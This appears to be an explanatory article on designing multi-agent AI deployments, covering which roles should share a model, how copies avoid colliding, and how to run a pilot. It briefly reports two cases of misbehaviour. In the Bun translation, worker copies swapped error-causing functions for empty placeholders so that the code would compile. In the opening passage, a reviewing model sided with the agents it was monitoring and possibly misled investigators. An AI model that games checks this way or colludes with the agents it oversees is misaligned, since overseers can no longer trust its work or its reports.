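An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same tasks, some possible and some impossible, to copies of one model and to a mixed group, with and without a message board. METR couldn't run such a test on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigators also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

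## Which parts of a deployment should share a model?

A designer can usually decide separately for each part of a system whether its agents should share a model, because the parts have different needs. Workers that build pieces of one program must produce pieces that fit together, while agents that vote should make different mistakes. The table gives a starting choice for each part. "Tested" means that an experiment compared the options directly, and "inferred" means that the choice follows from arithmetic or from experiments on a related question.

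| Part | Starting choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A strong model, even if the workers use a cheaper one | Tested, by one company on one project |
| Parallel workers | One model for all of them | Inferred |
| Voters | Copies of the best model, or a mix if a pilot favours it | Tested, mostly on questions with fixed answers |
| Reviewer | A copy in a new session, plus a second model if it is about as capable as the author | Tested on short programs |
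| Final selector | A test, or else a model unlike those that wrote the candidates | Judges' bias tested, remedy inferred |
| Fallback | Another provider's model, with prompts already tested on it | Inferred |

### Planner and workers

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tested whether a planner and its workers need the same model. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how groups of agents wrote a new version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual alone. Planners made the design decisions and split the goal into tasks, which workers carried out. Cursor graded the results on a hidden test suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the costs from Cursor's chart.

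| Planner | Workers | Cost | Hidden tests passed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | graded only informally |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | graded only informally |

After four hours, the four teams that Cursor graded formally had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests. The two mixed teams did about as well as the two one-model teams, and an Opus planner with Composer workers cost about a quarter as much as Opus in both roles. Most of the saving came from the workers, which cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the cheapest run. Price per token explains only part of this gap, because the GPT-5.5 run also used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run used 2.6 billion. The Decoder, however, attributes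 the gap almost entirely to price.

Cursor sells Composer 2.5 and also calls Grok 4.5 its own model, so it benefits if cheaper workers look good. The result also seems to contradict the study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which weak subagents hurt the performance of a strong orchestrator. The weak subagents in that study included GPT-5 nano, whereas Composer 2.5 scores about as well on benchmarks as GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Cheaper workers are a reasonable choice if the designer has checked that they reliably follow detailed instructions.

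A planner's price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of the whole team. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so many fewer tokens that its planning cost slightly less. Its workers then used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers, and the whole run cost two thirds more. Perhaps the shorter plans left more for the workers to figure out. Designers therefore have to test the planner and workers together.

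No published experiment compares one model with several across a large pool of workers, so the case for giving them all the same model is indirect. Copies of one model are more likely to make matching choices where the instructions leave something open, and the designer has only one set of instructions to write and test. Every worker may misread the same instruction, but a mistake that appears everywhere is easy to notice and correct. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. When the goal was to make the code compile, the copies began replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. They stopped doing this within a few hours of one change to a prompt. Workers running on several models might have developed different bad habits, each needing its own correction.

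### Voters

Copies of the strongest model are the safer choice for a vote when the alternatives are clearly weaker. Models of similar strength are worth trying together, as the diagnosis experiment with three doctors suggests. The effective number of votes levels off quickly as copies are added, so a designer who already has five votes from one model will probably gain more from a different model, a document or a test than from five more copies. This last point is an inference, which a small pilot can check.

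Whatever mix of models the voters use, they should answer before they read each other's work. Microsoft does this in Model Council, a feature of Researcher, the report-writing agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Microsoft, Council sends one question to a GPT agent and a Claude agent at the same time, keeps both full reports and adds a summary. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that a third model judges the two reports. Two reports can't produce a majority, so users benefit from seeing where they differ.

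### Reviewers

Another copy of the same model is the easiest reviewer to add. Sumner had two other copies of Claude check each piece of translated code. They saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One noticed that the new code, which compiled and looked plausible, released a block of memory that a library was still using and would later release again. Copies can therefore find serious faults in each other's work, although Sumner did not compare them with reviewers on another model.

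Two large products have one company's model review the work of another company's model. In one of them, GitHub Copilot, an agent called Rubber Duck reviews the coding agent's work. GitHub built it on the view that a model checking its own work has the same blind spots it had when writing. The coding agent can request a review after drafting a plan, after a complex change, or after writing tests but before running them. In the first version, GPT-5.4 reviewed sessions that ran on Claude. In May, GitHub (2026) added Claude as the reviewer of GPT sessions and upgraded the reviewer of Claude sessions to GPT-5.5.

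GitHub's Rubber Duck has GPT-5.4 review Claude Sonnet 4.6's work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks from real projects, the pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Opus 4.6 alone. It scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that span three or more files and would normally take at least 70 steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. GitHub did not report results for a second Sonnet session as reviewer or for GPT-5.4 working alone, so the gain could come from having any reviewer or from GPT-5.4 being the better programmer.

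Microsoft's version, called Critique, has GPT draft a research report and Claude revise it. gauravanand (2026) writes in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that the purpose is to separate generation from evaluation. In Microsoft's internal test on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, Researcher with Critique beat previously reported systems by 7.0 points, or 13.8%, according to longform.social's *Microsoft adds multi-model AI to Copilot Researcher, raising accuracy stakes* (2026). Those systems differ from Researcher in many ways, so the result can't show how much of the lead came from using Claude instead of a second GPT session. GitHub and Microsoft both sell access to models from several companies, so they have a reason to present using a variety of models as an advantage.

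The code-review experiment by Xiang and colleagues is the most direct comparison of copies of the author model with other models as reviewers. It supports adding a second model only if that model is about as capable as the author.

Cursor also gave some reviewers the worker's full transcript, some only its output and some only the codebase, and ran a few on different models. Lin reports that no single kind of reviewer caught everything and that combining different kinds helped, but gives no figures for each kind. Changing what copies of one model read requires no new supplier, so it makes sense to try that first.

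### Selector and fallback

When a test can show which candidate is right, it is a better way to choose than a judge model. If a model has to choose, it should not be a copy of one that wrote a candidate, because judges tend to favour their own answers. A model from a third company avoids the most obvious bias but may still resemble one of the models being judged more than the other. Using more judges doesn't necessarily help. When Anthropic graded the output of its research system, it tried several judges for different qualities and found that a single call with one prompt gave the most consistent scores and matched human judgment best.

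The fallback needs to be prepared in advance because nobody has time to adjust it during an outage. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in its SQLite test, but with the existing prompts the model went into runaway loops that no other model had produced. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. An operator who discovered such a problem during an outage would have no working system.

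### Keeping copies from colliding

Copies of a model with the same prompt need something to make them act differently, which engineers call symmetry breaking. The simplest way is to assign each copy its own subtask. When Cursor first ran many agents on one project, it let them choose tasks from a shared file and lock the file while claiming one. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they held locks too long or forgot to release them. Without locks, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor solved most of these problems by having some agents plan tasks and others complete them.

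In Claude Code's agent teams, according to alexop.dev, a lead agent assigns tasks or lets its teammates claim them, a lock on each task's file prevents two teammates from claiming the same one, and tasks that depend on others wait until those are finished. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the feature as experimental and off by default, with known limitations in task coordination.

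When the work is a simple list, giving each agent a number in its prompt can replace both a planner and a lock. With twenty workers, worker 7 takes files 7, 27, 47 and so on. The workloads may be uneven if some files are much longer than others. Putting each agent's number in its branch names would also have prevented the name clash in Anthropic's game-building test.

Staggered starts help when copies need the same resource. Suppose twenty copies contact a server that can handle one request per second, and all of them fail. If each waits exactly ten seconds, they will collide again. If each waits a random whole number of seconds up to 60, a given copy has a second to itself with probability

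(59/60)¹⁹ = 0.73

and the rest can try again over a longer interval. A program should draw the random number, since copies asked to choose freely often make the same choice.

Copies also need separate places to work. About two minutes after Sumner started the full translation, one copy ran a command that set aside all unsaved changes in the shared folder, another restored them, and then another command discarded changes altogether. Giving every copy its own working folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner created four folders with 16 copies in each and banned the commands that affected other copies' files.

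Better coordination software can matter more than the choice of models. Cursor compared an old and a new version of its system with the same models and time budget. With Grok 4.5 in every role, the old version produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, and Cursor stopped it. The new version produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Its planners made sure that no two branches of the plan settled the same design question. A neutral agent resolved conflicting edits, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. After four hours, the old version passed 11% to 77% of the hidden tests, depending on the model mix, and the new version passed 73% to 85%.

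### What a second company's model costs

Besides the risk of adding a weaker member, using a second company's model means another contract and another party that sees the data. Microsoft, for example, excludes Anthropic models from its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to process European customers' data within the region. It turns them off by default for customers in the EU and UK and does not offer them in its government clouds. Word, Excel and PowerPoint have a separate setting, which Microsoft turns on by default for organisations in the EU and UK that joined after 25 March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, Critique, which includes a review by Claude, is the default when Anthropic models are enabled. Customers who keep those models off for legal reasons therefore don't get the review.

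Each model also needs its own prompts and tests. Cursor wanted to test every combination of planner and worker but ran only a few. Five models make 25 combinations, and a sixth adds 11 more. This work recurs with every update, so a second model is worth keeping only as long as its benefits justify the extra work.

### Running a pilot

A pilot on the deployment's own tasks is better evidence than published results about other tasks and older models. It can follow five steps:

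1. Collect tasks that resemble the real work and whose right outcome people can establish. Anthropic began with about 20 queries, which is enough to detect a change that raises success from 30% to 80%. Differences of a few points between two good models need several hundred tasks.
2. Run the strongest model twice on every task, in separate sessions, and a second model once. Save all the answers before any agent sees another's.
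3. Among the tasks that the first run failed, count how many the second run of the same model solved and how many the second model solved. Also count the tasks that only the first run solved.
4. Give the selector the pairs of answers in which exactly one is right, in random order and without the models' names. Compare how often it chooses correctly with the result of always taking the stronger model's answer.
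5. Build the most promising designs and compare them with one strong agent that has the same budget in dollars. Use tasks that played no part in the earlier steps, because the design that came first on one set was probably also a little lucky.

The third step shows how much independence a second model adds, and the fourth shows whether the system can use that independence. If the selector does no better than always choosing the stronger model, the designer can stop there.

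The equal budget in the last step matters because spending more can improve results by itself. In Anthropic's analysis of one web research benchmark, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Doubleword, which offers a similar system, cites a report that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 17.8 points higher with parallel subagents than as a single agent. That gain is hard to interpret without knowing what each setup spent. The money for extra agents could also buy a stronger model, and Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

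When two designs attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they differ help to rank them. If the first solves b tasks that the second fails, and the second solves c that the first fails, the difference b − c should be larger than about

2√(b + c)

before the designer relies on it. With b = 18 and c = 8, the difference is 10 and the threshold 10.2, so even a ten-task lead isn't quite enough.

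### A code migration

Suppose a company wants to translate the 1,200 files of a payment service from Python into Go, with an orchestrator, twenty workers and a review stage. File-by-file translation is unusually easy to divide among agents. The tests call the service from outside, so they can check both the Python and Go versions. Bun also had this advantage, because its test suite made over a million checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in.

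Every agent in the Bun migration ran on Claude. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. The migrated code passed the entire test suite on every platform but introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig evaluates the expression inside an "assert" check in every build, but release builds leave out the Rust check that replaced it and any code inside it, so one necessary function stopped running. Two Claude reviewers had read every line. Nobody has tested whether another model would have noticed these faults. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

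In the payment migration, the orchestrator runs on model A, the strongest the company has tested. It writes a guide that covers how to translate each common Python pattern and sets the names that several files share. Engineers read the guide, and a few workers try it on three files, as Sumner's workers did, before the rest start.

All twenty workers run on one model, either A or a cheaper one. Say A costs $6 per file, the cheaper model costs $1.50, and repairing a faulty file costs $30. The cheaper model saves $450 per hundred files, enough to repair 15, so it loses its advantage if it produces 15 more faulty files per hundred than A. A designer should insist on a much smaller gap, because some faults will go undetected and cost far more than a repair. Each worker gets its own folder, a numbered branch and a list of files. One program runs the tests and assigns the failures to workers by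 file, so the workers don't compete to run the tests.

A second company's model is most likely to help at the review stage. In a pilot with invented figures, A translates 200 files. All pass the tests, but engineers find that 24 behave differently from the originals. The company tries three review teams on these files. The last two columns apply the results to the remaining 1,000 files, of which 120 would be faulty at the same rate.

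| Reviewers | Faults found in pilot | Sound files flagged in pilot | Faults that would escape | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of A | 10 of 24 | 9 of 176 | 70 | 45 |
| Two copies of A | 12 of 24 | 12 of 176 | 60 | 60 |
| One copy of A and one of B | 17 of 24 | 26 of 176 | 35 | 130 |

If the second reviewer runs on model B instead of A, 25 fewer faults escape and engineers deal with 70 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if an escaped fault does more harm than about three false alarms, which is almost certain for a payment service. But the pilot is small. Among the faults that the first copy missed, B found seven and the second copy of A found two. If those nine are all different faults, two equally good reviewers would split them at least that unevenly almost one time in five. The company could run both second reviewers on the first few hundred files, then keep the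 better one.

| Slot | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | A | Tested elsewhere, by Cursor on one project |
| Twenty workers | A, or one cheaper model for all of them | Pilot decides which; sharing one is inferred |
| First reviewer | A, in a new session that sees both versions of the file and the guide | Tested elsewhere, on tests written without sight of the code |
| Second reviewer | B | Pilot decides |
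| Final selector | The test suite, with an engineer for disputed flags | Inferred |
| Fallback for workers | B | Inferred |

Neither reviewer can change the code. Each has to supply an input on which the Python and Go versions give different results, and a program checks that input by running both versions on it.

Model B can replace the workers during an outage if the company has already tested the guide and prompts on it. It should start only on parts of the service that no worker has begun, because two models working on the same part are more likely to settle open details differently. When B writes the code, the company should also reverse the order of review, so that a copy of B reviews first and A reviews second once it is available again.
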